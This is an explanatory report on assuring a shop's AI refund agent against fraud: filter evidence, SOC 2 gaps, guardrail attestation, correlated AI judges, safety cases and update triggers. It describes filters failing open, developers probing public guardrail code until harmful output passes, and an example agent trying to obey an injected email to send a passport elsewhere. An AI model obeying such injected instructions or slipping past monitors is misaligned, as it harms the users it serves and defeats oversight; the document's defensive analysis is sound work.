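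Matching counts can't expose a wrongful refund that every layer examined and approved. To find such refunds, the shop has to compare a sample of paid refunds, including ones nobody has complained about, with its orders and customers' payment records.

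## Evidence about layers that other parties run

Many of the counts that the shop compares come from the gateway firm. The firm may report that it scanned all 3,000 of the day's messages, but the shop can't look inside the gateway to check. It has to judge the firm's evidence on four separate questions: whether the filter exists, whether it ran on a particular request, whether it was the expected version, and whether it catches attacks. A supplier may offer a certificate as proof that its filter works when the certificate shows only that the filter exists.

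| Evidence | Does the layer exist? | Did it run on this request? | Was it the expected version? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | Only on the supplier's word | No evidence | The version at the time of writing | The supplier's own figures, if any |
| Contract terms | The supplier has promised it | No evidence | A promise to announce changes | A promise, if the contract sets a target |
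| Auditor's report | Yes, during the period examined | No evidence about single requests | Indirect: the auditor may have tested how the supplier controls changes | Only against the supplier's own commitments |
| Direct testing | Yes, if test attacks trigger it | Only for the test requests | A hint, if its behaviour changes | The best evidence, for attacks like those tested |
| Signed records | Yes, if the supplier's entries are true | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No evidence |
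| Attestation | Yes | The best evidence | The best evidence, for the code it covers | No evidence |

The rows are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence for the middle two questions, but not for the last. An attestation is a signed statement that particular code ran on particular data. It can show that a filter handled one customer's message, but not that the filter works. Testing is the best way to find that out, though a filter that stops every test attack one day may be down the next. The shop therefore needs at least two kinds of evidence.

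A contract gives the supplier a reason to keep its promises and can secure better evidence, though it doesn't show what the software does. US bank regulators long ago matched the evidence to the risk. FFIEC's *Service Provider Oversight*, archived in 2013, suggests that a bank's contract with a higher-risk supplier may give the bank or an independent party access to evaluate the supplier's performance. For lower-risk suppliers, standard audit reports may be enough. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, using a third party does not diminish a bank's duty to operate safely and lawfully. These rules don't bind a shop, but it is in much the same position because it loses the money if the gateway fails.

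### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppliers often answer questions about their controls with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which accountants produce under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a "type 2" report: the supplier's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results. The opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed and whether they operated effectively throughout a stated period.

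The auditor measures the controls against the supplier's own service commitments. If the gateway firm has committed to scanning all traffic for jailbreaks, the auditor can test whether it does. But a firm that has never committed to a miss rate can get a clean opinion for a filter that misses most attacks. The report also covers only a set period, so one for the year to June can't cover a filter that the firm installed the following September. Deloitte's (2025) checklist for readers therefore includes gaps in the period as well as exceptions that the auditor found.

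When a supplier relies on subcontractors, its management chooses between two ways of presenting them in a SOC report. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and the opinion covers both. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the carve-out method excludes the subcontractor's services from the system description and the examination. The supplier must still disclose what the subcontractor does and what types of control it expects the subcontractor to have. In SOC for Cybersecurity, a separate kind of examination, management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that a third party performs.

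Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* notes that, under both methods, the SOC report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. An auditor who gives a clean opinion assumes that customers operate them. For example, a gateway firm may state that its filter protects only customers who switch it on and remove the accounts of departed staff.

### Two clean reports and a control nobody examined

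Even when every report is accurate, carve-outs and customer lists can leave a gap between them. In the invented example, the gateway firm rents its classifier from another company. When the classifier can't finish a scan, it returns the text with an error note, and some program has to read the note and hold the message.

| Report | What the auditor tested | What the report leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
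| Classifier company, clean opinion | The classifier runs, and staff approve each change to it | Customers must check every response for the error note |
| Gateway firm, clean opinion, classifier carved out | The gateway sends every message to the classifier and obeys a "block" | The classifier company must scan the text; the shop must choose what happens to unscanned messages |

Neither auditor tested whether the gateway reads the error note. The classifier company's auditor left that to the customer, the gateway firm. The gateway firm's auditor examined only messages with a verdict, because scanning was the subcontractor's responsibility. The shop has chosen "hold unscanned messages" in its settings, but the setting has no effect if the gateway treats every message without a "block" verdict as clean.

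Somebody has to compare the classifier company's list of customer controls with the gateway firm's description of its own controls to find the gap. The audit firm Schellman recommends asking whether the organisation that relies on a subcontractor actually operates the customer controls in that subcontractor's report, a question that would prompt this comparison. The shop can ask the gateway firm this, then make the classifier time out in a test environment and see whether the message gets through. An inclusive report might also have exposed the gap, but only if both companies had agreed to take part.

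Audit quality also varies. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), accountants warned that the push for quick, high-volume reports could reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA then planned to monitor peer reviews more closely from June at firms that do SOC 2 work. The journal has also warned that an auditor's deal with a compliance software vendor can threaten the auditor's independence, for instance if the deal restricts which evidence the auditor can obtain. The shop should at least find out who signed the opinion and who brought that auditor in.

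Even a sound report doesn't rule out a serious incident. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM, an AI gateway involved in a malware incident in March 2026, advertised SOC 2 status on its enterprise page.

### Proving that a filter ran

An auditor who examines a whole year can't tell the shop whether the filter handled one message on a Friday evening. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that can. They were concerned about developers who advertise a safety filter and then skip it or weaken it. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer in which code runs isolated from the rest of the machine. The platform that provides it can sign statements about what ran inside. The process has four steps:

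1. **Measure the code.** When the filter program starts, the platform computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes a line of the code. The developer loads the private agent afterwards, so the agent can stay secret.
2. **Bind the message and the response.** The program runs the agent under the filter's control, then computes a second hash from the user's message and the final response.
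3. **Sign.** The platform signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the developer can't reach.
4. **Verify.** The user computes the first hash from the filter's public source code and the second from the message and response. If both match and the signature is genuine, the declared program handled this exchange.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the filter 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification failed every time. Working cryptography should give this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the team built the system correctly.

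The sealed environment added about 34% to processing times on average, and each signature took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, because the filter and all its supporting software had to fit in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month.

The filter's accuracy is the greater weakness. Llama Guard 3, which checked for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. The proof is still valid when the filter misses an unsafe case. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing responses against it until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

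The proof also covers less than its name suggests, because Llama Guard itself ran outside the sealed environment in these experiments. The measured program sent text to it through OpenRouter, the relay service that had changed a model's behaviour in Khan's tests. The proof therefore shows that the program requested a verdict and handled the answer as its code specifies. Whether the real Llama Guard gave that answer depends on the outside services, and Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust those services.

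For the refund agent, the shop would want the second hash to cover the customer's message, the tool call and the refund's reference number. The system also allows a version in which the hash covers only the response, but then a proof for "Your refund is on its way" would fit every conversation that ended with those words.

### Which version answered

An outside model can also change while its name in the customer's settings stays the same. In Yang's October 2026 study, for example, an older Claude model answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches. Twelve of those batches followed a refusal, but for most of the 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. Yang drew no conclusion about why the provider switched models.

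Yang had planned to base the main results on whichever version answered most often, expecting changes to be rare. After the switch, that rule would have left complete results for only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang instead reported all the batches and analysed the two versions separately. The separate analysis was possible only because each call's record identified the version that answered. The older results for GPT-5.5 had no such field, so nobody can tell whether the version also changed during those runs.

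Recording the version once a day would miss a switch that affects only some calls. The name in the request doesn't reliably identify the version, because it may be an alias such as "deepseek-chat", which refers to whatever model the provider currently offers under that name. When Yang repeated the Claude tests with exact version names, the provider served the requested version every time. The shop should therefore request exact versions and still record the version returned for each call.

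A model's exact version doesn't fully determine its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in one of Yang's collections and 48 in another that used different instructions and batch sizes. The record should therefore identify the instructions and settings too. The provider also supplies the model name in each response, so checking that name can detect a switch the provider reports openly, but not one it hides by returning a false name.

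### How independent is the auditor?

Auditors have begun to use AI agents themselves. An auditor with no financial tie to the gateway firm may still run the same model as the gateway's filter and miss the same attacks, a problem that professional rules on independence barely cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit on three separate scales. In the paper, "substrate" means the models, tools, filters and hosting that a system depends on.

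| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What software the two sides share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The provider or operator, who controls the logs |
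| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud; different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after the event, but the provider could have made a false entry at the start |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained model in common, with fixed-rule checks that others can repeat | Nobody, unless they break the attestation system itself |

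The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved clean opinion, because a captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor who shares the audited firm's blind spots will miss the fault, and altered records can support any conclusion. If the gateway firm pays an outside auditor who uses the firm's own model and tools to review the firm's own logs, the audit scores 2, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0.

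A supplier that won't disclose its software can score at most 1 on the second scale. Vendors will object to this cap, as Ghanem and Al-Bander expect, but without it a supplier would score higher by keeping its software secret than by admitting to a shared model. Disclosure has to cover the rules loaded when the system runs, because one filter package shipped with most of its rules silently missing.

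Ghanem and Al-Bander also model what different audits would find. An outside firm that uses the same AI model family as the company it audits would find and report 8.9% of missed faults in its worst category. An internal team with different software and attested records would reach 51.6%. These percentages come from assumed inputs, not measured audits, so they shouldn't guide a purchase. The overall grade is also crude. Audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the same model, so a reader should ask for all three grades.

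None of the grades measures how much the evidence covers. A signed, attested record can be excellent evidence and still cover only the first half of a message. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. For the gateway, this would distinguish a full scan that found nothing from one that stopped at the filter's length limit.

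### Nine judges and two votes

Part of the case for the scale on shared software rests on a finding that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics turns that into a number of votes:

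> effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one pair on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

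This measure differs from Yang's equivalent layers, which are based on the joint miss rate and each layer's own miss rate. Kohli's result also provides little direct evidence about audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative and note that the judges were scoring generated text, but the judges did that in only one of Kohli's side experiments. In the main task they classified sentences, and people disagreed about many of them, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose.

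Later work makes the general pattern more credible. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using another vendor's model helped somewhat. The panel still did better than any of its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on Kohli's three language tasks and found they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Other measures, based on comparing the panel with the spread of human answers, put the same judges at between 2.3 and 6.5 people. The count depends on the measure, but it was far below 32 on all of them.

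If the gateway firm reports that three AI reviewers approved its filter, the shop should count their approvals as about 1.7 independent opinions, assuming Kohli's correlation applies. The shop would probably gain more evidence from a fixed-rule check it can repeat, such as comparing the firm's log with its own, than from a fourth AI reviewer.

### Secrecy and privacy

A supplier can have good reasons to withhold evidence. Proof-of-Guardrail needs public source code so that users can compute the expected hash, but publishing a filter's code lets fraudsters practice evading it in private. An auditor could instead read the code in confidence and publish only its hash. The shop could then verify that the audited code ran on a request, but it would have to trust the auditor's judgment that the code works well. SOC 2 reports make a similar compromise by restricting their use to the supplier and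 parties who know the system well enough.

Collecting stronger evidence can weaken privacy. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher grades require keeping more records for longer, and that these may contain personal data. They advise limiting tamper-proof storage to the records the auditor's conclusion depends on. The gateway firm can also store a hash in place of the customer's message, but a plain hash does little to protect a short message, because anyone could hash a few thousand likely sentences about broken kettles and look for a match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it and keeping the number secret. If the firm later deletes the message and the number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.

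The shop can avoid much of the conflict by asking about results rather than methods. It needs to know that a scan finished and which version ran it, but not the threshold or the list of forbidden phrases.

### A request to the gateway firm

For the refund agent, a minimum request could look like this:

| The shop asks for | What it would learn |
|---|---|
| A record for every request: reference number, time, whether the scan finished, how much of the text it covered, the verdict, the action taken, and the version of the filter and its rules | Whether the filter ran on a given message, and in which version |
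| The firm's signature on these records, and a daily hash of the log, lodged with an outside party | Whether anyone changed the log afterwards |
| The full SOC 2 type 2 report, with exceptions, carved-out subcontractors and customer controls, plus the classifier company's own list of customer controls | Which controls no auditor examined |
| Permission to send test attacks through the shop's own account and to simulate a classifier failure in a test environment | Whether the filter works, and whether it fails open |
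| Ten days' notice of changes to the filter, its rules or its subcontractors, or notice within a day for urgent fixes | When the shop has to repeat its tests |

The request leaves out source code, detection thresholds and other customers' data. It also leaves out attestation, which would rule out false log entries but is hard to justify for a filter that can't determine whether a refund is due. Attestation would be more useful to the shop if the gateway approved payments.

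A small shop may not have enough bargaining power to get all this. It should at least insist on the record for each request, because without it the shop can't connect a wrongful refund to anything the gateway did. If the firm refuses, the shop can keep the filter but should count its miss rate as 100%. The product of the four miss rates in the illustrative calculation would then rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. The upper bound would stay at 5%, because it comes from the refund check that the shop runs itself.

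## Building one safety case from the parties' separate evidence

The shop now has test results, code reviews, bank statements, signed records and audit reports from four organisations. No single item supports its claim of at most four wrongful refunds a quarter. The shop can connect the evidence to the claim by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

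Safety cases became much more common after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud's *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the public inquiry told operators to present their safety assessments as safety cases and to update them regularly. Makers of medical devices and road vehicles now write safety cases too.

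*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also needs a context, meaning the conditions under which the argument applies, and a list of defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step if true.

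For example, the shop might claim that it never refunds the same order twice. Its evidence is a test in which the refund check rejected all 200 duplicate requests. The argument is that every refund passes through this check, and the context is the current refund code and list of tools. One defeater is that the overnight job resends failed payments without calling the check, so the test results, though still correct, no longer support the claim.

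### Why one party can't write the whole case

McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), they describe an attempt to write a single safety case for a self-steering ferry. They used software that traced confidence from each piece of evidence up to the main claims. The attempt failed because the argument needed too many claims that depended on each other in complicated ways. Several parties shared responsibility for those claims and weren't necessarily willing to show each other all the details.

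The shop would have the same problem. To argue that the provider's filter works, it would have to describe a filter it cannot inspect. It would also have to rewrite parts of the document whenever any of the four organisations changed something.

DNV divides the case into modules and connects them with assume-guarantee contracts. In each contract, a party guarantees what its component will do if listed conditions hold. The contract for the ferry's motion planner, for instance, guarantees a next position that keeps the ferry safe. It assumes that the planner receives data on every obstacle and on the ferry's own movement, that someone has entered a valid route, and that the positioning system will move the ferry where the planner directs. The sensing component's contract guarantees the data, and the company that deploys the ferry guarantees the route. The positioning system is very complex,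 but the team could rely on its guarantee without analysing its parts because it already had its own assurance and a good track record.

Each component gets a module showing that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Each connection between components gets a separate module showing that one party's guarantee satisfies another party's assumption. These connection modules are easy to neglect because no supplier is responsible for them. For example, the refund check assumes that it receives the account that paid for the order, but the payment library guarantees only the customer's current account. The shop can therefore pay a wrongful refund even when both components meet their guarantees.

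The shop has to find such gaps because it is the integrator, the party that combines the components. It can close this one by having the library return the original account, or by changing the refund check to stop relying on the library. McGeorge and Glomsrud point out another advantage of separate connection modules. If the shop replaces its gateway, it needs a new module for the gateway and has to recheck the connections to it, but the modules for the other components can stay the same.

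### Components certified before anyone knows their use

Car makers and their suppliers have a similar arrangement. A supplier may develop a brake controller before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, such as a minimum voltage, and certifies the controller on that basis. The car maker then has to show that those assumptions hold in its vehicle.

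Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, recommend this approach for machines that use AI. They note that some assumptions cannot be met by any other component. For example, detecting workers with an infrared camera relies on the assumption that their body heat shows through their clothes. The manufacturer may therefore have to restrict what workers wear near the machine. The shop's claim has a similar restriction, since it excludes help from staff.

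Adler and Klaes would have each manufacturer argue that its particular measures are sufficient for the particular use, rather than grade each component's safety and require a high grade from every supplier. Industrial standards use such grades, called safety integrity levels, to determine which measures engineers must apply. Adler and Klaes doubt that this can work for AI. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 uses, while AI models for common classification tasks typically make an error between once in ten and once in a thousand uses. The standards also don't specify how effective each software measure has to be, so nobody can tell which AI measures would be equivalent.

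### The refund agent's case

The table sets out the invented shop's safety case. Its percentages are the illustrative ones from the earlier calculation, and "attempts" means attempts like those in the shared test set.

| Layer and its guarantee | Assumptions | Who must meet them | Evidence | Still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: the model and its filters stop 90% of attempts | The tested version answers; the filters scan the whole text | Provider; shop and gateway firm | Test verdicts; version named in each response | The filter fails open |
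| Gateway: the filter stops 90% of attempts | The classifier finishes each scan; the gateway holds messages that have no verdict | Classifier company; gateway firm | Test verdicts; signed record for each request | Nobody has tested what happens when the classifier fails |
| Shop: the refund check stops 95% of attempts | Order and payment records are correct; every payment passes through the check | Shop's data staff; shop's engineers | Code review; test verdicts; bank statement compared with orders | The overnight job pays without the check |
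| Bank: the fraud check stops 80% of attempts | The bank receives the final account and amount; its fraud rule stays as tested | Shop; bank | Test verdicts | The bank hasn't agreed to give notice of changes |

The last column is the most useful for a manager deciding whether to launch the agent. The overnight job is the most serious entry because it bypasses the strongest layer, but the shop's own engineers can fix it. Testing a classifier failure takes perhaps a day, if the gateway firm cooperates.

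The shop can't make the provider's filter fail closed, but if the shop's own refund code holds refunds from unscanned messages, the shop no longer needs the provider to keep the filter running. An integrator with little bargaining power can often replace a supplier's promise with its own check in this way. The shop has no such check for the bank's rule, so it would have to repeat its tests of the bank regularly.

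The table leaves out how the filters and the fraud check work. The shop only needs to explain why the test verdicts support each guarantee, and can cite the test reports for the rest. McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend this separation because safety cases in industry tend to fill up with project plans and descriptions of methods, which make the argument hard to find.

### Barriers and assumptions

The four layers are barriers, so a fraudster must get past all of them to succeed. A guarantee, however, depends on every one of its assumptions being true. If the order records are wrong, the refund check can fail even though every payment passes through it. Adding a barrier can only reduce the number of successful attacks, as long as it doesn't interfere with the others, but each added assumption is another way for the argument to fail.

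Suppose a guarantee depends on four assumptions, and the shop thinks each has a 98% chance of holding. In the worst case, no two ever fail together, so the four 2% chances of failure add up to 8%, and the chance that all four hold is 92%. If they always fail together, that chance is 98%. With ten such assumptions, the minimum falls to 80%, and raising it to 95% would require 99.5% confidence in each one.

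These percentages are judgments. McGeorge and Glomsrud decline to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case because they see no objective way to do so. The calculation still gives the shop a good reason to rely on as few assumptions as it can.

The shop might be able to leave some layers out of the argument. The refund check alone lets through 5% of 400 attempts, or 20, which is far too many. If the refund check and the bank miss attempts independently, together they let through 1%, or four on average. That seems to match the limit, but an average of four means more than four in about 37% of quarters. If the text filters stop half of the remaining attempts, the average falls to two and the shop exceeds its limit in only about 5% of quarters. (Both percentages assume that attempts succeed independently of each other, which would be false if a successful method spread online.)

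So the shop only has to show that the provider and the gateway together stop half of the attempts that the refund check and the bank both miss. This is much easier to support than a claim that each stops 90% of all attempts, although the shop still has to measure this rate on the attempts that the other two miss. If the evidence for one filter later proves poor, the claim may still hold.

### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

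A company needs more than a miss rate to estimate how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could get from a miss rate to that estimate. The paper's hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

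Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets through and how long it takes. The developer also bans suspicious accounts, but banning testers would slow down the test, so it instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

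This gives the extra time an attacker would need, which the developer enters into an "uplift model":

> yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that each needs 20 days with an unguarded assistant to reach a 20% chance of success. If 40 of them persist that long, about eight succeed. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, and only five people persist for all 60, about one succeeds. These figures are invented, and the real model covers every length of time people might persist. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

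The testing continues after release because users may discover and share new ways around the safeguards. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly failed and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, however, and describe their formula as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also have no solution for harms that happen too fast for a developer to react.

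Refund fraud is one of those harms. If a forum post brought 100 attempts an hour and 1% succeeded, the shop would reach its quarterly limit in about four hours. The shop needs a response that a person or program can carry out within minutes, such as cutting the agent off from payments.

The method also depends on the developer controlling the deployment. One of its claims is that the safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's own policies and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. For the refund agent, outside organisations run three of the four layers and could weaken them without meaning any harm. The developer also promises to repair failing safeguards within a month, but the shop can't repair the provider's filter. The shop could still use the uplift model, but it would have to list as assumptions that other parties will keep their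 safeguards in place and repair them on time.

### Contracts that a program enforces

Most of the contracts in the shop's case are statements that people have to check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes contracts that a program, called the Airlock, enforces before every action. The parties write their conditions in a formal language. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action meets those conditions. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

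In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. It tries to obey, but it cannot prove that the address is permitted, so the Airlock blocks the transfer. This check doesn't require identifying the email as an attack or determining whether the agent is honest.

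For the refund agent, one condition could be that the payments for an order never total more than the customer paid. The design also deals with the slow bank that might cause a duplicate refund, because its payment module records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if no answer arrives. The agent then couldn't prove that a second €60 payment is within the limit.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, even a malicious one, under seven assumptions. One is complete mediation, meaning that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Another is that the system's records are accurate. If the order record contains the wrong price, a valid proof can lead to a wrongful refund. The parties must also have written the right conditions, since a contract that covers only bank payments won't prevent the agent from giving away vouchers.

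They sort the ways of handling such assumptions into four groups, which would also suit the shop's table:

- **Proof:** the shop proves that its code adds up earlier refunds correctly.
- **Assigned responsibility:** the gateway firm agrees to hold messages without a verdict and to answer for failures.
- **Mitigation:** the shop compares the bank statement with its orders every day, which limits the damage from a wrong record.
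- **Accepted risk:** the shop knows that some customers will lie about broken kettles and launches the agent anyway.

The paper doesn't measure how often an agent could find the required proofs in time, or what resources the search would take. The approach also can't be used to prove that a text classifier will recognise a fraudulent story, so the filters need a different kind of contract.

### Contracts with probabilities

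In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) attach a probability to each guarantee. They argue that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. One layer checks the plan before the agent acts, another checks whether conditions permit it, and the third monitors the action. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

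One example is a care-home robot with three layers, whose guarantees hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. From these rates alone, all three guarantees hold at once at least 77% of the time. If failures are independent, the figure is 78.7%. The most useful calculation uses each layer's success rate on only the cases that earlier layers handled correctly. If those rates are assumed to be 94% for the second layer and 96% for the third, all three guarantees hold in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, of cases.

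These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that require independent trials don't apply directly. A developer would also have to re-estimate the rates after every model change.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula based on how often each pair of layers fails together, but they warn that its result improves as shared failures become more common. The formula gives 78.5% when each pair fails together 0.5% of the time, and 86% when the rate is 3%. A company could therefore report a better figure because one faulty model had disabled all its layers at once.

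The formula leaves out a correction for cases in which all three layers fail, so its result is a maximum, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a minimum. In their main example, the formula gives 83.0%, while their exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 82.6%. A safety case should not use the formula's result as a guaranteed minimum.

Shared failures can be good or bad, depending on whether the layers are barriers or assumptions. The table uses the robot's individual rates to compare independent failures with the greatest possible overlap.

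| | Independent failures | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All three guarantees hold | 78.7% | 90% |
| All three fail together | 0.04% | 5% |

If the robot is safe only when all three guarantees hold, overlap between failures helps because fewer cases contain a failure. But if any one layer could have prevented the harm, overlap makes harm 125 times as common. The shop's layers are barriers of this second kind, so it should report how often all of them fail. Reporting a high chance that all of them work would not be enough, because the remaining cases could all be successful frauds.

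### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she thought they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

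The shop could easily do the same. If the agent has run for a year without a known fraud, whoever fills in the table may assume that every layer works and look for documents that confirm it.

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for faults into the method, for example by requiring defeaters for every step. For each contract, McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. For each connection, they ask whether one party's guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it was false. Asking the second question would have exposed the confusion between the customer's current account and the one that paid. Requiring defeaters goes some way towards Leveson's alternative, but an author who wants approval can still list only defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

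An outsider has less reason to do that. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares a Google DeepMind safety case with what older safety-critical industries expect. The case concerns whether a model can scheme, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers warn that without a definition of the system, readers can't tell what the case covers. They also want each safety requirement matched to a test and a required level of statistical confidence. An author who already knows the system well may not notice these gaps.

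The reviewer's incentives matter too. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the testers earn large sums for defeating the safeguards and own no shares in the company. The shop could hire a reviewer on similar terms, with a bonus for each defeater that forces a change to the agent or the claim.

Authors can also state their doubts openly by tracing confidence with three-valued logic, as McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest. Each claim is true, false or undecided. A claim about how the gateway behaves when the classifier fails would be undecided until someone tested it, and so would any conclusion that depended on it. This is less precise than a percentage, but it prevents strong evidence about the refund check from hiding a lack of evidence about the gateway.

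None of these measures would have protected the Nimrod if the people in charge had ignored the results. Before the agent launches, a manager should have to respond in writing to each open defeater and name who accepts the risk.

### Keeping the case current

A correct safety case can become wrong within a month. Lee and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem for AI because a business may be unable to freeze a model that another company runs, whereas aircraft makers can freeze their software after certification.

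*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a system that partly automates the updates. The system links claims in the safety case to live measurements, so that a change in the measurements can prompt a revision. These measurements are called safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it gives reason to doubt the related claim. The shop could use the share of messages with a completed scan as an indicator for the gateway.

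*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that such thresholds let bad results count against a claim but don't let long periods of good results formally strengthen it. Experts have to take the good results into account in occasional reviews. This caution mostly helps the shop, since a clean log may only mean that a monitor was disconnected.

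Some developers are vague about when they will update a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that may revise its cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail about what would make this necessary. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend deciding this in advance. They distinguish triggers, which require a new assessment, from validity boundaries, beyond which the case no longer applies.

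For the refund agent, the shop could set these rules:

| Event | What it affects | What the shop does until it has new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A response names a model version that the shop hasn't tested | The provider's guarantee no longer applies | Counts the provider's miss rate as 100% and checks whether the claim still holds |
| Fewer than 99.5% of messages have a completed scan | The gateway's guarantee needs a new assessment | Holds refunds from unscanned conversations |
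| Someone adds a tool or a bank credential | The shop's guarantee that every payment passes through the check no longer applies | Keeps the new tool or credential switched off |
| The bank announces a new fraud rule | The bank's guarantee needs a new assessment | Lowers the refund limit to €50 |
| The shop detects more than 400 attempts in a quarter | The whole claim no longer applies | Sends every refund to staff |
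| The shop finds a wrongful refund that every layer approved | The whole case needs a new assessment | Searches for similar refunds and stops that kind of payment |

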